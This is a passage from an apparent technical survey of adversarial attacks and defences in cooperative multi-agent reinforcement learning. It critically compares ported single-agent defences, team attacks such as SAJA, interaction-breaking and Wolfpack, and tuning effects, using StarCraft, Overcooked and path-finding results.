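When Misalign attacks only part of a team, it picks the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from the others'. It stayed strong when it attacked at least half of the agents. Andam and colleagues also used this selection rule to choose victims for the Hadamard attack. In the two-square task that needs all three agents, with two victims and a budget of 0.25, the team lost a further 58% of its clean return when victims were chosen by this rule rather than at random. Averaged over all tasks, the extra loss was 11.5% in Level-Based Foraging and about 6% in the other two sets. With seven victims on 10m_vs_11m, the extra loss was 14% at a budget of 0.05, but the rule made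 no real difference at 0.09 or 0.15.

### When a robust equilibrium exists

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) extends the state-adversarial decision process to several agents. In its Markov game with state perturbation adversaries, each agent has its own adversary, and the budget ε may differ from agent to agent. Each adversary's reward is the negative of its agent's.

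A robust equilibrium is a set of policies, one for every agent and every adversary, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. If v_i(s) is agent i's value from state s, then for every agent and every state

v_i(s) if adversary i deviates ≥ v_i(s) if nobody deviates ≥ v_i(s) if agent i deviates.

He and colleagues state that such an equilibrium, which may involve random choices, exists under five conditions: rewards are bounded, there are finitely many states and actions, the rules of the game do not change over time, each action of an adversary in a given state produces a different false state, and all agents share one reward. The shared reward lets them treat all the adversaries as one player and all the agents as another. As *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) summarises the argument, the result is a two-player zero-sum game with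 finitely many strategies in which neither player forgets anything. Such games always have an equilibrium.

In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) reach a less hopeful conclusion in a closely related model. They prove that a robust equilibrium does not always exist, and neither does a policy that is optimal for the agents from every state. However, a policy that maximises the worst-case expected value does exist.

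A small example shows how an equilibrium can fail to exist. An agent is in one of two rooms and stays there. Pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1 per step in room 1, and pulling the right lever gives the same reward in room 2. The adversary can make the agent observe either room. Whatever the adversary does, always pulling left gets the maximum reward in room 1, and always pulling right gets it in room 2. An equilibrium would therefore have to get the maximum in both rooms, which is impossible when the adversary can make them look the same. The example seems to meet all five conditions, and He and colleagues count a single agent as a special case of their game, so their existence theorem probably needs a further condition. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with a single agent in 2020.

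Averaging over starting states removes the problem. If the agent has a 60% chance of starting in room 1, always pulling left guarantees an average reward of 0.6 per step, and no other policy guarantees more.

Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be bad for the team. Suppose a lever pays only if both of two agents pull it. If both always pull right, neither can gain by switching to left on its own, and the adversaries cannot affect them, so this is a robust equilibrium. A team that starts in room 1 with probability 0.6 would earn 0.4 per step, when it could have guaranteed 0.6.

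## Single-agent defences as baselines in cooperative tasks

Researchers who propose a defence for teams often compare it with ported defences, which are single-agent defences rebuilt inside a cooperative learning algorithm. The ported defence usually loses, and a sceptic could call the comparison unfair on any of four grounds:

- Its inventors designed it for a different threat model.
- Its objective ignores the agent's teammates.
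- Its budget ε and regularisation weight λ suit another game.
- The researchers ported it carelessly, since they wanted their own method to win.

These complaints are sometimes justified, but leaving out ported defences would be worse because they are the control. Suppose undefended QMIX wins 10% of its games under attack and a new team defence wins 70%. The new defence trains on attacked observations and also has a term that models teammates. A ported defence that trains on the same attacked observations without that term shows how much the term contributes. If the ported defence wins 65%, the term adds about 5 points, and if it wins 15%, the term adds about 55.

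A single-agent defence ported to a cooperative task is an informative baseline only if it uses the same learner, perturbation budget and tuning effort as the method it is compared with. It should also withstand the attack it was trained on. If it does but fails against a different attack, the defence itself is limited because its robustness doesn't transfer. If it fails against the training attack, or nobody tested this, a low score elsewhere may only reflect a faulty port.

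### Four techniques rebuilt in QMIX

In *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted four single-agent techniques to QMIX and tested the resulting teams against one another's attacks. They are a different group from Guo, Chen and colleagues, who attacked QMIX and MAPPO in 2022.

- **FGSM training.** The team learns from observations that FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, has perturbed.
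- **Regularisation.** SA-DQN's penalty, calculated for each agent and summed, joins QMIX's ordinary loss with λ = 0.1.
- **ATLA.** A second team, which learns with MAPPO, outputs a perturbation for every agent and receives the negative of the first team's reward.
- **PA-AD.** A second QMIX team picks a harmful action for each agent, and one FGSM step looks for an observation that leads to it.

Training and testing used the same l_∞ budget, 0.05 on 2s3z and 0.2 on the other three maps, with every agent under attack at every step. Defended teams trained for 405,000 steps and undefended QMIX for 205,000. The table gives each team's win rate without an attack, then its lowest win rate under the FGSM, ATLA and PA-AD attacks, with 32 games per test. Two Marines fight one Zealot on 2m_vs_1z, three Marines fight three Marines on 3m, and three Stalkers fight three Zealots on 3s_vs_3z.

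| Training | 2m_vs_1z | 3m | 3s_vs_3z | 2s3z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no defence | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 2 |
| FGSM | 87 / 85 | 92 / 77 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 94 |
| Regularisation | 100 / 77 | 34 / 82 | 100 / 82 | 98 / 95 |
| ATLA | 53 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 3 |
| PA-AD | 100 / 98 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 95 |

An objective that ignores teammates can still protect a team. FGSM training treats each agent separately, yet it raised the lowest win rate from almost nothing to at least 77% on every map. PA-AD's attacker takes the team into account, because its reward rises when the whole team does badly. Training against it beat FGSM training by 1 to 13 percentage points. With 32 games per test, none of these leads is convincing alone, but all four favour training against PA-AD.

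There is also a theoretical case for porting the regulariser. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, proved a team version of the bound behind it. For n agents,

V(s) − V_attacked(s) ≤ [√(2n) R_max/(1 − γ)²] × √D,

where D adds up, over the agents, the KL divergence between an agent's action probabilities with and without the attack, at its largest. Keeping each agent's own actions stable therefore limits the team's loss, even though the penalty never refers to teammates. But if an attack changes every agent's behaviour equally, the bound grows in proportion to n. To give a team of ten the guarantee that one agent has, each agent's divergence must be a hundred times smaller. A λ that suits one agent may be too small for ten.

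### Ports that went wrong

The 2023 port of ATLA failed. Its teams won no games against FGSM on three maps and 3% of games on 2s3z. On 3m they won only 2% against the kind of attack ATLA trains against, while undefended QMIX won 81%. Guo and colleagues report exploding gradients during training and gave the attacker's networks a learning rate of one millionth. Like Zhou and Liu, they blame the size of the joint observation that the attacker must choose.

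ATLA's attacker was also weak. On the three larger maps, undefended QMIX still won between 74% and 90% of its games against this attacker, whereas FGSM cut its win rate to 5% or less. A team learns little from training against so weak an opponent. These zeros are evidence that ATLA is hard to port, but they do not show how a well-trained learned attacker would affect a cooperative team.

On 3m, the team trained with the regulariser won 34% of its games without an attack and 82% or more with one. This may be because the agents adapted to perturbed observations during training and lost some of their ability to read clean ones. Guo and colleagues started from a trained QMIX model and trained it under FGSM, with λ at zero for the first half and at 0.1 for the second. The scores therefore reflect FGSM training and the penalty together, and the penalty's own contribution is unknown. On 2m_vs_1z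 and 3s_vs_3z, the regulariser's lowest score was slightly below that of FGSM training alone.

The 2023 penalty formula also differs from SA-DQN's. In SA-DQN, the penalty stops widening the preferred action's lead in a state once that lead reaches the margin c. The 2023 formula adds up the leads over all of an agent's observations and stops widening them once the total reaches 10. If the code follows this formula, large leads in some observations can switch the penalty off while an attacker can still change the action in others.

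### Attacking observations and actions together

SAJA, the attack the 2025 paper is named after, perturbs an agent's observation and then the action the agent chooses. It runs 20 steps of PGD for each to find changes that lower the team's estimated value and move the action away from the original. The budgets were 0.02 for observations and 0.05 for actions, which range from −1 to 1.

Guo and colleagues tested it on a predator-prey game in which three agents chase one prey or six chase two. The teams of three in the table learned with MADDPG, which trains each agent's policy using a value network that takes input from the whole team. The teams of six learned with FACMAC, which adds a mixing network like QMIX's. PA-AD and ATLA are single-agent defences adapted to this game, while M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG, was designed for several agents and trains each one on the assumption that the others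 will act harmfully. The table shows mean team reward when the attack hits three agents. In teams of six, those three are chosen at random at each step.

| Team | No attack | Observations only | Actions only | SAJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, no defence | 134.6 | 131.8 | 129.7 | 127.3 |
| Three agents, PA-AD | 140.4 | 135.7 | 133.1 | 130.7 |
| Three agents, ATLA | 122.3 | 119.8 | 115.0 | 113.8 |
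| Three agents, M3DDPG | 136.3 | 136.5 | 129.5 | 127.4 |
| Six agents, no defence | 311.6 | 307.0 | 301.2 | 296.6 |
| Six agents, PA-AD | 314.4 | 306.9 | 307.9 | 299.3 |
| Six agents, ATLA | 316.3 | 313.4 | 311.6 | 306.2 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that existing defences cannot stop SAJA and that a well-defended team may even be more vulnerable to it. The PA-AD team of three lost 6.9% of its reward (9.7 points), compared with 5.4% (7.3 points) for the undefended team. Rewards had a standard deviation of about 70 across episodes, and each mean covers 2,500 episodes, so the difference of 2.3 points has a standard error of nearly 3 and could easily be chance. Under attack, the PA-AD team still collected more reward than the undefended one.

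PA-AD and ATLA protect observations, so the observations-only column is the fairest test for them. But the attack in that column is too weak to separate good defences from bad ones. It lowered the reward of the undefended team of three by only 2%, leaving almost no loss for a defence to prevent. In all 12 tests on undefended teams, random noise of the same size lowered the reward more than this gradient attack did.

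The budgets are a further problem. The paper gives no training budget for PA-AD or ATLA, so readers can't tell whether the test perturbations were within the range these defences trained for. M3DDPG's training perturbation was the gradient of the team's value with respect to the actions, multiplied by 0.001. An entry of the gradient would have to be 50 to produce a perturbation of 0.05, the size used in the test. M3DDPG therefore probably trained on much smaller perturbations than it faced in the test, and its loss of 5.0% under the actions-only attack is weak evidence about the method.

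Guo and colleagues also had to alter M3DDPG, replacing each agent's own value network with one shared network and perturbing all the agents' actions at once when updating it. The change is reasonable, but without a test at the training budget, readers can't check whether it preserved the defence. They trained PA-AD and ATLA for 4 million steps, and M3DDPG and the undefended teams for 2 million. They tested only defended teams whose clean reward was comparable to the undefended team's or higher, which may have excluded the most robust candidates.

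### Hiding one half of the team from the other

In May 2026, Lee, Kang and colleagues published a stronger attack in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They split a StarCraft team into two groups and try to cut the connection between them.

1. For each agent, estimate how much every entry of its observation depends on the other group's actions.
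2. Set the entries that depend on them most to zero, which hides the other group from the agent.
3. With some probability, replace the smaller group's actions with the ones that are least related to what the other group is doing.

Their defence, IBAL, trains QMIX under this attack with a new random split in each episode. They compared it with QMIX teams trained under random noise, FGSM and ATLA, and with three defences for teams: ERNIE, ROMANCE and WALL. WALL is earlier work by some of the same researchers. Every method started from a QMIX model with 1 million steps of training and then trained for 10 million steps.

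FGSM and ATLA needed few changes to work with multiple agents. At each step, FGSM perturbs one randomly chosen agent's observation with ε = 0.1, in the direction that lowers the value of that agent's chosen action. ATLA's attacker is a PPO agent that adds noise to one randomly chosen agent's observation. The paper states no limit on that noise.

The table averages the published win rates over six maps, each with five seeds. EGA and Wolfpack are attacks that replace agents' actions with ones to which QMIX assigns low values. ROMANCE trains against EGA, and WALL trains against Wolfpack. In the last column, one agent does nothing for the whole game.

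| Training | No attack | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One agent disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no defence | 97 | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 | 25 |
| Random observation noise | 97 | 87 | 73 | 55 | 5 | 31 |
| FGSM | 97 | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 | 33 |
| ATLA | 97 | 91 | 68 | 63 | 11 | 27 |
| ERNIE | 97 | 85 | 72 | 55 | 7 | 29 |
| ROMANCE | 98 | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 | 40 |
| WALL | 98 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 | 38 |
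| IBAL | 99 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 80 |

FGSM training gives a win rate of 97% under FGSM, compared with 74% for undefended QMIX, but only 9% under the interaction-breaking attack. This failure to transfer has little to do with the defence's single-agent origins, because the three defences designed for teams fail almost as badly.

The ported baselines also serve as controls. ERNIE beats FGSM training only under EGA, and by a single point, so its design for teams adds no visible benefit in this experiment. Training on random noise does nearly as well as FGSM training against every attack except FGSM itself, which suggests that most of the robustness that transfers comes from seeing noisy observations of any kind.

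ATLA's result is harder to judge because Lee and colleagues never tested it against its own attacker. It reaches 91% under FGSM, so this port is much better than the 2023 one. But on the four maps where they timed training, ATLA took 106 hours on average, compared with 55 for FGSM training and 56 for IBAL.

### How far outside the training budget the attack goes

When the attacker sets an entry of 1 to zero, it changes that entry by ten times the FGSM budget of 0.1. StarCraft also uses zeros to represent a dead or invisible teammate, so the mask changes what the observation means, much as SHIFT does when it removes a pedestrian. Training inside an l_∞ ball of 0.1 does not expose a defence to observations masked in this way.

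The mismatch is even greater for the attack on actions. In testing, the attacker replaces actions with probability 1/K, where K is the largest size allowed for the smaller group. On three of the six maps K is 1, so the attacker controls one agent completely, and FGSM training cannot help that agent.

A fairer control would use ordinary adversarial training against the new threat. Lee and colleagues come close to this with two variants of IBAL, which replace the zeros with Gaussian noise or an FGSM perturbation in the same entries. They write that one agent was disabled in this test, but IBAL's scores match those it got under the interaction-breaking attack, so that description is probably wrong. If so, the comparison below is under that attack.

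| Training | 8m | MMM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| IBAL with FGSM in the selected entries | 38.5 | 77.6 |
| IBAL with Gaussian noise in the selected entries | 78.1 | 71.9 |
| IBAL | 88.4 | 88.7 |

MMM is a battle between mixed teams of ten that include a healing unit. The variants presumably keep IBAL's attack on actions, and on MMM the FGSM variant wins ten times as many games as plain FGSM training. So more of IBAL's lead over the ported defence seems to come from training on altered actions and chosen groups than from the zeros. This still counts in IBAL's favour, because choosing what to train against is its main idea. But the gap of about 80 points between IBAL and FGSM training reflects both the value of that idea and the effect of having seen the test attack before.

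Tuning was unequal as well. Lee and colleagues tuned only the settings that IBAL adds, such as K and the number of masked entries, and left the shared QMIX settings at their defaults. FGSM training used the same budget on every map. Lee and colleagues also chose IBAL's settings using results on 2s3z and 8m with one agent disabled, which is one of the reported tests, so IBAL's scores there are probably a little too high. Better tuning is unlikely to raise FGSM training from 9% to 86% under the interaction-breaking attack, but it could matter for smaller gaps, such as the one between FGSM training and ATLA.

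Single-agent defences also fail less completely when the learner is not QMIX or the task is not StarCraft. With MAPPO as the learner, FGSM training raised the win rate on 2s3z under the interaction-breaking attack from 11% to 45%. In Level-Based Foraging with ten agents, it raised the success rate from 56% to 76%, while IBAL reached 95%. A result from one learner on one set of maps is therefore weak evidence that a single-agent defence is useless in cooperative tasks.

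Even the plain FGSM results depend on the threat model. On 2s3z, undefended QMIX won 58% of its games in the 2026 experiments, with ε = 0.1 and one victim at a time, but 5% in the 2023 experiments, with ε = 0.05 and all five agents attacked. The 2023 agents were trained far less, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the damage was much greater with half the budget, so a baseline's score means little without the number of victims.

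### RADIAL in a rearranged kitchen

Wang and Liu (2025) provide the clearest mismatch in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*. Their attacker changes the environment, and the agent sees the changed environment correctly. They used the game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, dish out the soup and deliver it. Before play starts, the attacker may make up to three changes to the kitchen, each of which puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot.

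The baseline was RADIAL-PPO, trained with an observation budget that rose from 0 to 1/255. Overcooked agents receive 26 numbers for each square of the kitchen instead of an image. In an encoding of this kind, an onion on a counter usually changes one of those numbers from 0 to 1, so the attacker's smallest move would be 255 times as large as RADIAL's largest training budget. Even as a limit on false observations, 1/255 seems to have been carried over from Atari without a reason that applies to Overcooked.

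Wang and Liu also proposed their own defence, BAT. It first teaches a trained agent to behave in altered kitchens much as it did in the normal one, then continues reinforcement learning on a mixture of normal and altered kitchens. Another baseline skips the first stage and trains on the same mixture. The scores in the table are averages over six kitchen layouts. In the last column, an attack algorithm selects the changes predicted to disrupt the agent most.

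| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training, no defence | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL did better than the undefended agent under attack on five of the six layouts. On Coordination Ring, for example, it scored 103.1 and the undefended agent 36.8. On Double Rings it did worse, with 15.1 against 39.4. It also lost a third of the clean score on average. Wang and Liu conclude that defences for l_p perturbations do not suit this threat, and say they included RADIAL only as a representative because no earlier defence targeted this threat.

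That conclusion is reasonable, but the scores are not evidence that RADIAL is a poor defence. Nobody tested these agents with false observations at 1/255, so it is unclear whether the port worked at all. The large drop in clean score suggests the weight on RADIAL's penalty may have been too high for this game. The same method barely reduced clean scores on new ProcGen levels.

The agent trained on varied kitchens is a much better control, because it faced the same kinds of change as BAT. Under chosen changes, it beats the undefended agent by 111 points, while BAT beats it by 146. Comparing BAT with RADIAL alone would have made BAT look far more original than it is. However, the experiment provides little evidence about partners, because a single policy controls both cooks and neither has to cope with a teammate that learned to play differently.

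### Separating failed transfer from unfair tests

The table below sorts the results by defence and threat model. "Protects" means the defended team clearly beat the undefended one under observation attacks. "Fails to transfer" means a defence that protects against observation attacks gave little protection against another threat. "Unfair test" means a low score cannot count against the defence, because the training budget was unknown or unsuitable, or because nobody had checked the ported defence against the threat it was designed for. Figures are win rates in per cent unless marked otherwise, with the undefended team's in brackets. In the two rows for 2026, the altered starting state is a 15% cut in the StarCraft team's initial health, which Lee and colleagues also tested. A dash means the study did not run that test.

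| Defence | Perturbed observations | Altered actions | Both together | Altered starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training, 2023 | Protects: 77 to 94 (0 to 2) | – | – | – |
| FGSM training, 2026 | Protects: 97 (74) | Transfers partly: Wolfpack 61 (40), EGA 71 (68) | Fails to transfer: 9 (6) | Transfers partly: 77 (66) |
| Regulariser with FGSM, 2023 | Protects: 77 to 95 (0 to 2), but poor clean score on 3m | – | – | – |
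| ATLA, 2023 | Port failed: 0 to 3 (0 to 2) | – | – | – |
| ATLA, 2025 | Unfair test: training budget unknown, attack weak | Unfair test | Unfair test: loses 3 to 7% of reward (5%) | – |
| ATLA, 2026 | Protects against FGSM: 91 (74), own attacker untested | Transfers partly: Wolfpack 63 (40), EGA 68 (68) | Probably fails to transfer: 11 (6) | Transfers partly: 73 (66) |
| PA-AD, 2023 | Protects: 90 to 98 (0 to 2) | – | – | – |
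| PA-AD, 2025 | Unfair test: training budget unknown, attack weak | Unfair test | Unfair test: loses 5 to 7% of reward (5%) | – |
| M3DDPG, 2025 | Unfair test: designed for altered actions | Unfair test: probably trained on much smaller changes | Unfair test: loses 7% of reward (5%) | – |
| RADIAL, 2025 | – | – | – | Unfair test: score of 44 (18) |

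## Building a defence into cooperative training

A defence for a team has to fit into a training process with parts that single-agent training lacks. MAPPO has a centralised critic, which is a value function for the whole team, and QMIX has a mixing network. With either learner, the agents often share one set of network weights (parameter sharing). A defence can be added as a penalty in the loss, as attacked training data, as a population of attackers, or as a wrapper around the finished policy.

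### Four places to add a defence

A smoothness penalty acts on the agents' policies. In MAPPO it isn't applied to the centralised critic, which is safe because the team doesn't use the critic after training. When agents share parameters, every agent's observations add to the penalty on the same network. If the code sums these contributions but averages the ordinary loss, the penalty for a team of ten is ten times that for a single agent at the same regularisation weight λ.

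Value mixing can let training reduce SA-DQN's penalty without making the team more robust. QMIX's agents have action values instead of action probabilities, and the penalty measures how far an attack can raise a wrong action's value above the preferred one's. Suppose an attack can put a wrong action ahead by 0.5. If the agent's network divides all its values by 10 and the mixing network multiplies its weights for that agent by 10, the team value and every action stay the same, but the penalty falls to 0.05. Logging how often an attack changes the agent's action would reveal that robustness hasn't improved.

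A team can train on attacked data in two ways. It can play normally while the program perturbs the recorded observations before each update, or it can play under attack. Only in the second case do the agents experience the results of being deceived. In both cases, the critic can keep receiving the true state, because an observation attack doesn't change it. PPO also has to calculate an action's old and new probabilities from the same perturbed observation. Otherwise, the ratio between them will mix the effect of the attack with the effect of the update. If the agents share parameters, one agent's attacked observations train all of them. In QMIX, playing under attack also gives the mixing network more training examples of joint actions in which one agent errs. Without attacks, these examples come mainly from random exploration.

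With a population of attackers, the value of a state depends on which attacker, if any, is active. Suppose a state is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under attack, and half of the episodes are attacked. A critic that can't distinguish the two cases learns a value of 6, so every action looks good in normal episodes and bad in attacked ones. Centralised training can fix this by giving the attacker's identity to the critic, or to QMIX's mixing network, while the agents still have to infer it. A shared policy also needs some way to identify which teammate is behaving oddly, since one set of weights has to handle every victim.

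A wrapper such as randomised smoothing is added after training, so it changes none of these parts. But each agent learned to play with teammates that had no wrapper. Even if the added noise rarely makes any one agent err, the errors add up across the team. In QMIX, the rule that the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action also holds only for the original values, not for noisy versions of them.

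### Four agents finding their way

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, combined penalties with attacked data and also tried smoothing after training. Four agents move on an 8 by 8 grid with a tenth of its cells blocked, and each has 64 steps to reach its own goal. Each agent sees a 5 by 5 window in three layers, which show obstacles, other agents and a hint towards its goal, giving 75 entries that are each 0 or 1. The agents share one network trained with PPO. It estimates value from the agent's own window, so the study doesn't test a centralised critic.

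The recipe called Adv-PPO starts from a trained PPO policy and adds four things:

- In 30% of the training examples, a gradient attack perturbs the observation.
- The loss includes the state-adversarial penalty at ε = 0.15, with PGD as the search method.
- A cheaper penalty compares the action probabilities before and after random noise of up to 0.08.
- The program keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack on separate episodes, rather than the one with the best clean score.

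The gradient attack uses a frozen copy of the original policy. When Ahmed instead updated the copy along with the agents, the policy soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring.

Adv-PPO+MACER continues from there with a smoothing term borrowed from image classification. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to an observation several times. It then estimates p_A, the share of noisy copies in which the agent still picks its usual action, and p_B, the share of the most common alternative. The penalty is

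max(0, 0.2 − (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]).

The part subtracted from 0.2 is the l_2 radius within which a smoothed policy provably keeps its action. With p_A = 0.84 and p_B = 0.16, the radius is about 0.1, so the penalty is also about 0.1. The penalty reaches zero when p_A is roughly 0.98 and p_B is roughly 0.02.

Ahmed tested the teams in 21 attack settings: one-step gradient attacks and PGD at five budgets each, Gaussian noise at four levels, randomly corrupted entries at four rates, and missing layers at three rates. Each setting had 30 episodes. Success is the share of agents that reached their goals.

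| Training | No attack | Mean of 21 settings | Worst setting | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| MACER added after training PPO | 59.2% | 65.0% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| MACER added after Adv-PPO | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

Adding the smoothing term after training gave the largest certificates but cut clean success below 60%. In the two versions that did this, a new network learned from the recorded behaviour of a finished team, and Ahmed explains that it then strayed into situations missing from the records. A bad action can also have a large certified radius. The certificate applies only to a policy with noise added at every step, and that noise cut clean success to about 65% for all five teams.

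The rise from 2.5% to 77.5% probably exaggerates the benefit of the defence. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to the one-step attack at ε = 0.20. But under PGD at the same budget, with ten steps and the worst of five random starts, plain PPO still reached 72.5% and the full recipe, Adv-PPO+MACER, reached 82.5%, a gain of 10 points rather than 75. At ε = 0.30, they reached 42.5% and 75.8%, a gain of 33 points. PGD should do at least as much harm as a one-step attack, so it was probably poorly tuned here, unless the 2.5% comes from another setting.

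It is also unclear how much the smoothing term contributes. Adv-PPO+MACER trained for 50,000 extra steps, with 40% attacked examples instead of 30% and a larger exploration bonus. A control with these changes but no smoothing term would have isolated the term's effect. Across the three Adv-PPO+MACER runs, the result in the worst setting ranged from 72.5% to 84.2%, but all three started from the same Adv-PPO policy, so this range does not reflect variation from the earlier stages.

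The task is unusually easy to defend because rounding every observation entry to 0 or 1 would remove an attack with a budget of 0.20, as with the unit types in StarCraft. Ahmed excluded any processing between the sensor and the policy, but a rounding wrapper would still be a useful baseline. It would not stop corrupted entries or missing layers.

Four agents on 64 cells also get in each other's way less than a hundred robots in narrow aisles would. One robot making a wrong move there could block many others, and Ahmed leaves open whether the gains hold with larger maps or teams. The parts of the defence need only local observations and a shared policy, so they could be tried in StarCraft, but Ahmed did not test them there.

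### How much ordinary settings contribute

A defence's benefit is hard to measure when the underlying learner is badly tuned. Li and colleagues ran 82,620 cooperative experiments that show how large this problem can be. The experiments covered 18 tasks: six with robot hands, six with drone swarms, three with traffic lights and three with voltage control in a power grid. The learners were MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. The researchers changed one of 15 settings at a time, which gave 34 versions of training, and ran each version with five seeds.

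Li and colleagues tested every version under 27 conditions: without a disturbance, during each of 13 disturbances, and after each disturbance had ended. Six disturbances altered observations, six altered actions, and one changed physical properties such as mass. The tests after a disturbance measure resilience, or how well a team recovers from the bad position the disturbance left it in. The study took about 230,000 GPU-hours.

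A team that did well under altered observations did not reliably do well under altered actions or changed physics. Good results when every agent was disturbed slightly also did not predict good results when one agent was disturbed strongly. These correlations come from ordinary teams, so they don't directly test whether a defence transfers, but the StarCraft results for ported defences are consistent with them. Clean return predicted robustness well under mild disturbances but poorly under severe ones, so tuning for clean return alone makes most sense when the expected budget is small.

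The table shows how the main settings affected clean return, robustness and resilience, averaged over the tasks.

| Setting | Average effect | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing | Harmful | Helped in StarCraft and with identical agents |
| Generalised advantage estimation | Harmful | Helped with simulated robots |
| Value normalisation (PopArt) | Harmful | Helped with simulated robots |
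| Early stopping | Helpful | Selection used robustness scores |
| Higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy | Helpful | – |
| Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU | Helpful | – |
| More exploration | Helpful for MAPPO and HAPPO | Varied by task for MADDPG |

Parameter sharing reduces the experience agents need for training, but agents at different junctions or in different parts of a power grid need different policies. Generalised advantage estimation blends short-term and long-term estimates of how much better an action was than average. Li and colleagues suspect that it works poorly when rewards are rare and uneven, because errors in the critic's estimates then build up. PopArt rescales the critic's targets to a steady range, which helps little if the rewards are already in a steady range.

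A critic that learns faster can keep up with the changing policy, so its advantage estimates are more accurate. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, and Li and colleagues suggest that units that were inactive in training can suddenly become active under a disturbance. Leaky ReLU passes on a small fraction of each negative input.

For early stopping, Li and colleagues saved the version of each team with the best combined score for clean return, robustness and resilience. That version can't score worse on this measure than the last one. If the final test uses the same attacks, the score will be too high.

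Choosing the best settings for each task raised clean return by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average, without any defence. Suppose an undefended team with default settings has a return of 100 under attack. Tuning alone might raise that to 135, so a tuned defence that reaches 125 could be worse than no defence, even though it beats the untuned team by 25%. Comparing a tuned method with untuned baselines can therefore produce the wrong ranking.

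Tuning matters for defences too. ERNIE, a defence for teams, became 66% more robust and its clean return rose by 89% when it used the settings chosen for the undefended learners. It may therefore perform much better than results at default settings suggest. Both percentages are probably somewhat high, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures they report. The main study also didn't include a learner with value mixing, so the settings may affect QMIX differently.

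### Penalties for teams

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ERNIE as adversarial regularisation of observations and actions. For observations, a penalty of this kind is close to the state-adversarial regulariser summed over the agents in the team. The penalty can be added to most learners, and experimenters have used it with QMIX, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. Each update needs a search for the most harmful perturbation, but there is no attacker to train. Like other penalties applied to each agent separately, it does not account for how much a mistake harms the team.

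Mutual-information regularisation, which Lee and colleagues list among earlier methods for teams, instead penalises how much an agent's action depends on what it has observed. This dependence is measured by mutual information, the average KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities after a particular history and its action probabilities averaged over all histories. Suppose two histories are equally likely, and an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) after one and (0.1, 0.9) after the other. The mutual information is then about 0.37. With probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), it would be about 0.02.

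The penalty doesn't require an attacker or a budget, so it suits cases where nobody knows ε. It can be added to any learner that has action probabilities, and the main extra work is estimating the average probabilities and choosing λ. Unlike a smoothness penalty, which only discourages different reactions to nearly identical observations, it also discourages useful reactions. In the covering-fire example, B should stay back when it sees that A has stopped covering, and a large λ would make B less likely to do so.

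### Training against changing attackers

ROMANCE trains the team against EGA, an attack on actions. Each attacker can intervene only a limited number of times per episode, each time forcing one agent to take the action to which that agent's own network assigns the lowest value. ROMANCE keeps a population of these attackers and generates new ones by evolutionary search, so that the team doesn't adapt to a single opponent. Lee and colleagues argue that this defence is still incomplete, because teammates can learn to help an agent that is attacked alone. Their Wolfpack attack therefore also targets the agents that help.

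1. A network trained on recorded play predicts the next few steps and estimates how much an attack would lower the team's value. The attack is most likely to start when the predicted loss is large.
2. The attacker picks one agent at random and replaces its action with the one that gives the lowest team value.
3. It calculates which teammates' values would change most if the learner tried to make up for the loss. These are the likely rescuers.
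4. It replaces the rescuers' actions for the next three steps.

The defence, WALL, trains a team under this attack for 3 million steps, starting from a QMIX team already trained for 1 million. The table gives win rates averaged over six StarCraft maps, with five seeds each. RARL trains against one attacker that adapts to the team, and RAP trains against a population of such attackers.

| Training | No attack | Random actions | EGA | Wolfpack |
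|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no defence | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

On 8m, a single four-step Wolfpack attack cut undefended QMIX's win rate from 97.6% to 11.4%. WALL's win rate under the same attack was 83.6%.

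Training with random actions is the simplest method in the table, yet it beats every defence except WALL under the Wolfpack attack. It needs no learned attacker, so it makes a good control for any new method that trains on altered actions.

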